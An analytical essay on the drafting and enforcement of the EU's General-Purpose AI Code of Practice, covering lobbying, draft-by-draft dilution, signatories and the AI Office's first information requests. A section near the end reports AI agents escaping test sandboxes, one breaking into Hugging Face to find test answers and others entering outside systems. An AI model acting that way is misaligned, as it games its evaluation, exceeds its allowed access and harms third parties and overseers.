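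Van der Geest said there were "many" workshops for providers and one for civil society, but the investigation doesn't say how many. Without that number or the minutes, it's hard to tell how large the difference was or what the companies did with the extra time.

The Commission did not reply before publication. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier later denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of the process, which describes separate workshops for providers.

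The Commission could have made a better case for those workshops. Providers know how they train and test their models, and drafters who don't talk to them may write rules that nobody can follow. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. But neither point explains why other participants couldn't read the minutes.

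The investigation also covered the consultants who supported the AI Office:

- Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was already working on the code.
- Intellera belonged to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.
- The Centre for European Policy Studies had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

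Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Summarising more than 300 submissions for chairs who had a few weeks to read them is sensitive, since a summary can leave out an objection or make it sound minor. The investigators did not present an example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could still be politically problematic.

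The groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). Table.Media's *GPAI code of conduct* (2025) reports that the groups said the Commission had still not answered their follow-up questions.

The investigators said the chairs had weakened several copyright duties and the code's treatment of discrimination. One of their copyright comparisons is misleading. They wrote that a prohibition on infringing uses had become "reasonable efforts" to reduce infringing outputs, but these were separate provisions, and the March draft kept both in a looser form.

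### The private draft in June

In June, AI companies received an unpublished revision of the rules on systemic risk. *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the revision brought fundamental rights and democratic processes back into the risk categories. It also kept outside evaluators but set conditions under which companies could use their own teams.

A week later, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, a nonprofit that campaigned for a stricter code. They did not identify which provisions these companies had weakened.

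In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) had promised a process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". Showing a new version only to companies would fall short of that. But the private draft was closer to the critics' position on fundamental rights than the public one, so private access didn't always produce a weaker text.

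### Complaints about the final text

On 9 July, the day before the code was published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that MEPs from several parties had sent the Commission written questions. The MEPs objected to "the last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and to weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation.

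The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* also describes a Commission presentation that alarmed writers and human rights groups because of "the deletion of public transparency". The published text does contain a duty to publish summaries where necessary. The lawmakers may have meant the loss of the separate Commitment, or they may have been responding to a version that the chairs then changed again. Either way, most of the weakening came before the last minute, because the March draft already required publication only where necessary.

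The Future Society also criticised the published text. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes the group's statement that providers had obtained "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management". The group wrote that companies "are now ultimately responsible" for identifying systemic risks and setting the threshold for unacceptable risk.

The word "now" is misleading, since companies set their own limits in all four texts. They also can't choose freely which risks to identify, because they must assess every risk on the code's list. The Future Society would have had a stronger argument if it had pointed to the common scale for risk tiers that the chairs dropped in March.

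Pour Demain warned that companies could release "highly capable and risky models" without the necessary checks, because the reports could come after release. Companies that qualify for the three-week delay can report after release, but they must still assess the model and find its risks acceptable before releasing it. Farrell also called the public transparency section "underwhelming" because companies only have to publish summaries. If anything, this understates the problem, because companies must publish those summaries only where necessary.

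Some earlier critics were more positive. *GPAI Code of Practice*, by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, lists among the final text's strengths that it "removed language that downplayed fundamental rights". The final text still leaves large-scale discrimination off the list of risks that every company must assess, but it again includes rights among the general categories that a company uses to look for other risks.

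On 16 July, Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led the Parliament's working group on the Act, accepted the code as a "compromise that retains core protections". They did so despite what they saw as intense lobbying, according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that they worried about how the code would be implemented.

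### The chairs' defence

The nine chairs and vice-chairs of the safety groups published their statement on the same day as the final text. Most of it is about what the Commission should do next, and only a few sentences defend the chapter. They don't mention the charge of dilution or any provision that became weaker.

The chairs wrote that they had incorporated feedback from "providers, civil society, and independent experts". The second draft's explanations support this, but the claim could be true even if the chairs had given one group's feedback far more weight than the others'.

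They also wrote that the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They didn't name the constraints, but the most obvious is that the code can only offer guidance on existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes.

That would be a good reason not to require permission before release, and possibly a reason to cut back on publishing reports, but it explains other changes poorly. For example, the Act requires adequate cybersecurity, so it is hard to see why the Act would have stopped the chairs from requiring every company to get an outside security review.

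The statement's boldest claim is that the chapter is "the best framework of its kind in the world". Even if this is true, it doesn't refute the charge of dilution, because the chairs were comparing the chapter with other frameworks, while the critics were mostly comparing it with earlier drafts or with what they believed the Act required. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) defended the chapter similarly, arguing that it would move companies towards safer practices.

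People often defend the code with three other arguments, but none of them appears in the July statement. The first is that the chairs made the text shorter and more precise. They had given similar reasons for restructuring the March draft, but did not use them to defend the final cuts.

The second is that flexible rules suit a young science. The chairs made this argument about safety mitigations in December, and signatories recognise in a recital of the final chapter that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". This is a good argument for letting companies choose their methods, but it doesn't justify removing deadlines for publication, which don't depend on how well anyone understands AI.

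The third is that getting many signatories was worth some concessions. This reasoning may well have influenced the Commission, but nothing in the statement suggests that the chairs gave up provisions to get signatures.

The code's weaknesses are clearer from the chairs' recommendations than from their defence of it. The chairs wrote that legal protection for whistleblowers had limitations and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel with anonymous communication. They had just reduced their March Commitment against retaliation to an example of a healthy risk culture, but they evidently still thought the problem was serious.

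The chairs also called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and said its existing staff were exceptional but few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. Staffing matters because many of the later changes replaced something easy to check, such as a fixed interval or a published security level, with a standard that needs expert judgement.

The chairs had written the chapter assuming that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold, which is based on the computing power used to train a model, might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones. That narrow focus is a reason to keep the duties demanding, since the few companies that can build such models can usually afford to test them thoroughly.

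### What the record proves about influence

The best evidence of who influenced the code comes from the boxes in which the chairs explained their changes to the first draft. The table shows some of the changes in the European Commission's second draft and the chairs' reasons for them.

| Change in December | Reason in the second draft | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report due by release, not before it | providers worried about seeming to need approval | looser |
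| Model cards accepted in place of published reports | providers found publication too burdensome and beyond the Act | looser |
| No need to send the AI Office the internal report | some respondents expected legal interference and extra work | looser |
| Main whistleblower rules listed | many stakeholders asked for them | more detailed |
| Framework requirements gathered in one place | some respondents found them unclear | clearer |
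| Minimum security level of SL3 | the chairs considered it appropriate | stricter |
| No cost-benefit exception after a decision to stop | not listed among the major changes | stricter |

The first two rows prove that providers had some influence. In both, the chairs recorded a provider objection and then made a change that addressed it, which is much stronger evidence than a lobby paper followed by a favorable edit. The table also shows that the chairs listened to others besides companies and sometimes tightened the text.

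But the boxes can't show whether a provider persuaded the chairs with a good argument or worried them by threatening not to sign, or whether the chairs would have made the change anyway. A chair might have welcomed the providers' complaint as a reason to drop early reporting if that chair already doubted that the Act allowed it.

The boxes also leave out most of the requests the chairs refused. Suppose providers asked for 200 changes and got 20, while civil society groups asked for 50 and got 15. Providers would have obtained more changes, but civil society groups would have had a higher success rate. Neither figure would measure how much the changes mattered. Moving a reporting deadline to after a model's release could easily matter more than ten clarifications.

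The chairs explained less in March than before and nothing in the final safety chapter, so the evidence is weakest for the last two rounds, when they removed the KPIs, the fixed security level and the advance assessments for the AI Office.

The strongest evidence for March comes from the investigation's findings on discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional risks, and the third draft moved it. The two companies are very unlikely to have written the same sentence independently.

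The identical wording proves that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but not that the chairs followed them. The papers went to member states, and the investigation doesn't trace how the request reached the chairs from there. The chairs also had their own legal reason, which they were still defending in July. Industry pressure probably helped, but it may have pushed the chairs towards a decision they already favoured.

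The same test applies to the critics. Benifei and his fellow negotiators demanded in March that fundamental rights return to the code, and by June those rights were back among the risk categories. If a request followed by a change proves that Google influenced the third draft, it also proves that the negotiators influenced the final one. It is reasonable to believe that both had some influence, but not that either was the only cause of the changes.

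Companies also didn't get everything they wanted. An AI governance specialist told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had pushed back against outside evaluation. Technology's Legal Edge reported that the requirement for outside evaluation remained, with exemptions, despite earlier talk of removing it.

Politics may also explain the weaker provisions. As EPRS pointed out, the Commission's priorities had changed since the Act, and by April 2025 it was promising to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive. In February, Virkkunen had promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The American government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. Benifei thought it "very naive" to believe that weakening the code would satisfy the Trump administration.

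The Commission's new priorities weren't entirely separate from lobbying, since companies had asked for lighter rules and could cite those priorities in their arguments. Virkkunen made her promise a week after criticism from Meta and Google. But the chairs could have felt pressure from the Commission to simplify the text even if no company had asked them to change a particular Measure.

Companies also had leverage, because a voluntary code achieves little if nobody signs it. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. The mechanism is plausible. When the final text came out, Virkkunen called the code "aligned with their needs", referring to AI stakeholders, and invited all providers to sign, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose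 AI code of practice*.

But the threat had limits, because the Commission could give the code general validity without any signatures. In February, months before the text was final, Meta announced that it wouldn't sign. The chairs had little reason to make concessions to a company that seemed certain to refuse, but more reason to make them to an undecided one.

The AI Office could settle much of this dispute by publishing the submissions, the minutes of the provider workshops and the June draft, along with a list of the requests the chairs accepted and refused. Verfassungsblog complained in April that the process lacked structured rules and transparency, unlike the drafting of harmonised standards, which follows an EU regulation. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) called for a public report on how the code was designed, including how its drafters should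 deal with lobbying by powerful companies.

### Whether complaints from both sides show balance

Industry disliked the final text too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association said that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to Transformer. Criticism from both camps doesn't by itself show that the chairs found a fair middle.

That doesn't follow, because both sides had reasons to complain about almost any text. Companies wanted a weaker code and campaign groups a stronger one, and either would give up the chance of getting it by praising a draft. In January, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, even though the developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The industry association also complained about the third draft, after the chairs dropped all the KPIs. Verfassungsblog noted that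 by July, companies were asking for a two-year pause in enforcement.

Nemitz and Oueslati called this "complain, then comply". They wrote that Google once said it couldn't handle requests under the right to be forgotten, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They didn't apply the same suspicion to civil society, but groups that want strict rules also have little reason to admit that a text is strict enough.

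The two sides were also often complaining about different things. If a company has to write a long report that nobody outside the AI Office will see, the company can fairly complain about the paperwork, and a journalist can fairly complain that the public gets too little information.

Statements are more informative when the speaker has changed position or is speaking against their own interest. Benifei called the March draft's treatment of fundamental rights dangerous and undemocratic but accepted the July text as a compromise, which suggests that the chairs had fixed part of what worried him. Mistral said it would sign and called the rules "manageable", even though it had reason to ask for lighter ones. Its statement makes the industry association's claim about a disproportionate burden less convincing, but it can't show whether the rules are strict enough.

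## The final text against company practice and in use

The last of the three baselines is what companies were already doing. The best public evidence of this is the safety policies that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where developers had promised to write them. These policies resemble the Frameworks that the code requires, but the companies wrote them voluntarily and chose their contents.

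### What companies had already promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve policies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it dealt with it as well as possible. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

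Stelling and colleagues noted that their criteria resemble some of the code's provisions, but they didn't test the policies against the code. The 18% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of what the code requires the typical company was already doing. It is more useful to compare the policies with the code subject by subject.

| Subject | Final text of the code | The twelve published policies |
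|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | company must describe and justify its limit | all below 25% on defining a limit |
| Risks nobody has listed yet | structured process for finding them | all between 0% and 10% |
| Risk scenarios | "appropriate" scenarios for each risk | only Meta and xAI published concrete ones |
| Changes to the policy | changelog with reasons | some commitments weakened without clear reasons |
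| Executive who monitors risk | part of the recommended structure, Chief Risk Officer as an example | median of 0%, Anthropic at 75% |
| Internal audit | part of the recommended structure, otherwise "if available" | seven of the twelve at 0% |

On most of these subjects, a company would have to go beyond its published policy to comply with the code. This includes the risk limit, even though the chairs had dropped the common scale, because many policies described the limit with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no way to measure them. Some companies would also have to widen their policies to cover the code's list of risks. Most policies covered two to four kinds of risk, so a signatory that had left out manipulation, for example, would have to start assessing it.

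The code is still fairly realistic. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that adopted the best provision in the twelve policies for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), it would score 75%. Much of what the code requires is therefore new to the average company but already in at least one competitor's policy, and a company that leads on a subject may have little to change. Anthropic, for instance, already had a detailed description of an executive role for risk, which the final text only recommends.

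The study also marked policies down for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", because outsiders can't predict from them what a company will do. The final code uses similar language. Its controls include regular outside security reviews, but only "as appropriate" and only for companies without enough expertise of their own. The study found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. The code has a similar problem, because none of its security rules apply to a model that is weaker than one anyone can download.

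Companies that signed the code didn't have noticeably better policies than those that didn't. The median score is 18% for the seven of the twelve companies that have signed at least the safety chapter, and 16% for the other five. Meta refused to sign but scored 21%, slightly above Google DeepMind, which signed and scored 20%, so a refusal to sign isn't a reliable sign of a weak policy. Both groups are small, however, and SaferAI had helped one of the non-signatories, G42, write its policy.

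The code makes the most obvious difference for companies that had not published a policy. Mistral is one of six that promised one in Seoul but had not published it when SaferAI did its scoring. It has signed the whole code, so if it has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a Framework, though the public may never see more than a summary.

### Why a written policy doesn't prove a practice

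xAI has done less than it promised in its policy. Stelling and colleagues report that it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although the policy committed it to sharing evaluation results. An earlier draft of the policy included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests were above them. The final version, from August 2025, left the thresholds out.

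By then xAI had signed the code's Safety and Security chapter, which requires it to describe and justify its risk tiers. The company may have sent the AI Office a more precise Framework than the policy it published, but outsiders can't tell. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, just before the Act's duties began to apply, so it counts as an existing model and the AI Office can't enforce the rules on it until August 2027.

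The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of voluntary commitments which found that companies had done most on labelling AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and least on protecting model weights. If that is right, the code's security appendix probably requires more than many companies were doing. It also means the chairs removed the fixed security level, SL3, in the area where companies had the weakest record of keeping their commitments.

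*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviews of whether companies follow their own policies, because this often remains unclear. The third draft of the code mentioned such reviews, but the final text relies mainly on companies' own assessments, which they don't have to send to the AI Office.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's method also rewards a company for having a threshold, even if the threshold is too high to catch anything dangerous. The AI Office faces the same difficulty with the code, because a company could describe and justify a poor threshold very thoroughly.

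### The official assessment and the signatures

The Commission found the code adequate on 1 August 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, it concluded that the code contributes to the proper application of the Act and left room for later monitoring and changes. The AI Board separately reached the same conclusion. Neither finding shows whether the code was watered down, because the test in Article 56 is whether a code covers the Act's duties, and a text could pass that test comfortably and still be much weaker than its first draft.

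On the same day, the Commission announced the first signatories, about 26 according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and separately named xAI for the safety chapter alone. Accexible was on the list in April 2026 but was gone by September. The list includes no reason for its removal.

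The safety chapter matters only for the few companies with the most advanced models, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of its reach. Other companies may also sign it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Most of the best-known Western developers of such models have signed. The main exception is Meta, which said as early as February 2025 that it wouldn't, and the chairs' later changes did not persuade it. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the list of signatories.

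xAI's partial signature is legally tidy. It can use the code to show that it manages systemic risk, but it has to prove in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency. It also makes it harder to treat the code as a single bargain in which companies accepted the parts they disliked for the sake of the whole.

Companies had practical reasons to sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, while the American government accused the Commission of forcing companies to sign. *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025), a law firm blog post, also warned that companies outside the code might face closer scrutiny. These incentives would have existed with a stricter text too, so any argument that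 a softer text would attract more signatures has to account for them.

The signatories now have a standing forum, the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is supposed to ensure that the code is applied consistently. The taskforce could settle what many of the vague terms mean. It also gives companies a regular place to discuss those terms with the regulator, the kind of arrangement civil society groups complained about during the drafting.

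### What companies have written since signing

There is little public evidence that companies rewrote their policies to fit the code. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could start to enforce the rules, that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. A company's own account like this is useful for identifying its promises but is weak evidence that it keeps them.

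Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because they found it more comprehensive. The new document can't be credited to the code alone, because California's SB-53 also requires large developers to publish such frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking them. The Californian law is stricter than the code about publication, which the code requires only where necessary to deal with systemic risk.

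No independent assessment of how well signatories comply with the final code seems to be public, partly because only the companies and the AI Office can read the full Frameworks and Model Reports. SaferAI suggested that later work could align its criteria with the code, but that work would still have to rely on what companies choose to publish. The weaker duty to publish therefore also makes it harder to check whether companies keep their other promises.

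The Commission has begun to clarify some of the Code's vague parts. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report focuses on Measure 8.1, where the Commission sees the greatest need for clarification, and contains a detailed checklist for companies. It interprets the Measures through their ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

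A report like this can restore some of the detail that a vague text lacks. If the AI Office uses the checklist when it reviews Frameworks, a company that makes one executive responsible for both product launches and risk monitoring will have more to explain. But the checklist appeared fifteen months after the code, so companies had to work for more than a year with a Measure whose meaning was unclear. The report also considers both proportionality, which tends to favour lighter duties, and the principle that a rule should be read so that it works, which tends to favour stricter ones.

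### What changed in August 2026

The Act's duties had applied for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their availability and impose fines on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

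Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains how the Commission's powers build on each other. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for documents and other information. If the information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then require the company to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. Article 101 allows fines for breaches of the Act and for misleading answers. Breaking a commitment in the code isn't itself grounds for a fine, but it may lead the AI Office to ask how the company is meeting the related legal duty.

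The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

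The requests were less clearly binding than the headlines suggested. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, says they were titled "Simple request for information". The Commission can also make a request by formal decision. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that it isn't publicly known which form the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic took.

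The choice of recipients is some evidence that cooperation brings lighter treatment. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that not every developer of advanced models got a request, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them. But signatories also received requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October she named two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, among the recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests.

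The AI Office also opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for reports from companies that build on the models. The code could not supply a dedicated whistleblower channel, but its chairs had called for one when they published the final text. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

### The agents that escaped their tests

The first serious test of the rules came from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. An agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) found an unknown flaw in the test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its test. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx reports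 that a configuration error had left those models connected to the internet, and that they got in through weak passwords or systems with no login.

Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered, among other subjects, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The final code has a control on this, which the chairs added after the second draft, and the regulator soon had a use for it.

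On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as required but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which of the incidents had happened in Europe. It had learned of some incidents from the press.

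The drafting may explain part of this gap, because the final text doesn't require companies to report near misses as they happen. An agent that breaks out of its test environment but does no serious harm could easily count as a near miss. A stricter rule might have given officials a running count, so that they didn't have to ask for one in November. It wouldn't have closed the gap completely, because Virkkunen also said that companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

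Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so some lawyers think an accident during an internal test falls outside it. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who took a middle position. The official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

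The answer matters for the code because several of its promises concern models that aren't yet on the market. Companies promise, for example, to protect unreleased weights and to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. If the lawyers are right, a company could break such a promise without breaking the Act, and the Commission couldn't fine it. The parts of the final text that most constrain development would then be the hardest to enforce. OpenAI may have another argument, because the Hugging Face attack happened a few weeks before the Commission's powers began.

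### Whether the wording made a difference

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them, ECO reported. Article 55 doesn't mention outside experts, but the code does, so her remark is the best sign that the code's wording has some force. She may have been speaking loosely. But if the AI Office shares her view, the regulator now reads a provision of the voluntary code into the law, and that will affect companies that never signed the code.

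Mätzler similarly says the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That goes further than the Act, which requires companies that don't sign to show only that they meet their legal duties. If he is right, every cut the chairs made to the code also lowered what the regulator expects of Meta.

This evidence still covers only the questions the AI Office asks, not their results. The office would probably have asked OpenAI about security after the Hugging Face attack even without the code, since the Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity. Its letters aren't public, so it is impossible to check whether they cite the code's Measures or only the Act. If the office asked how a company complies with Measure 6.2, rather than only about "adequate" protection, that would show that the code's wording matters.

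By early November the Commission had not announced any breaches or fines and was still analysing the first replies. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow. Three months is a short time for a regulator to build a case against a large company, so the lack of penalties is not evidence that the final text is too weak to enforce or that companies are complying well.

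The public record also can't show how companies would have behaved under an earlier draft. If the December text had become final, OpenAI would have had to bring in accredited outsiders to review its security, who might or might not have noticed the flaw in its test environment. The Commission could learn something about this by comparing the companies it is already questioning that used outside reviewers with those that relied on their own staff. Another useful test would be for the Commission to evaluate, under Article 92, a model whose Model Report it already has. If officials found a dangerous capability that the company had missed, they would have to decide whether the company had broken the code or the final wording had allowed the mistake.
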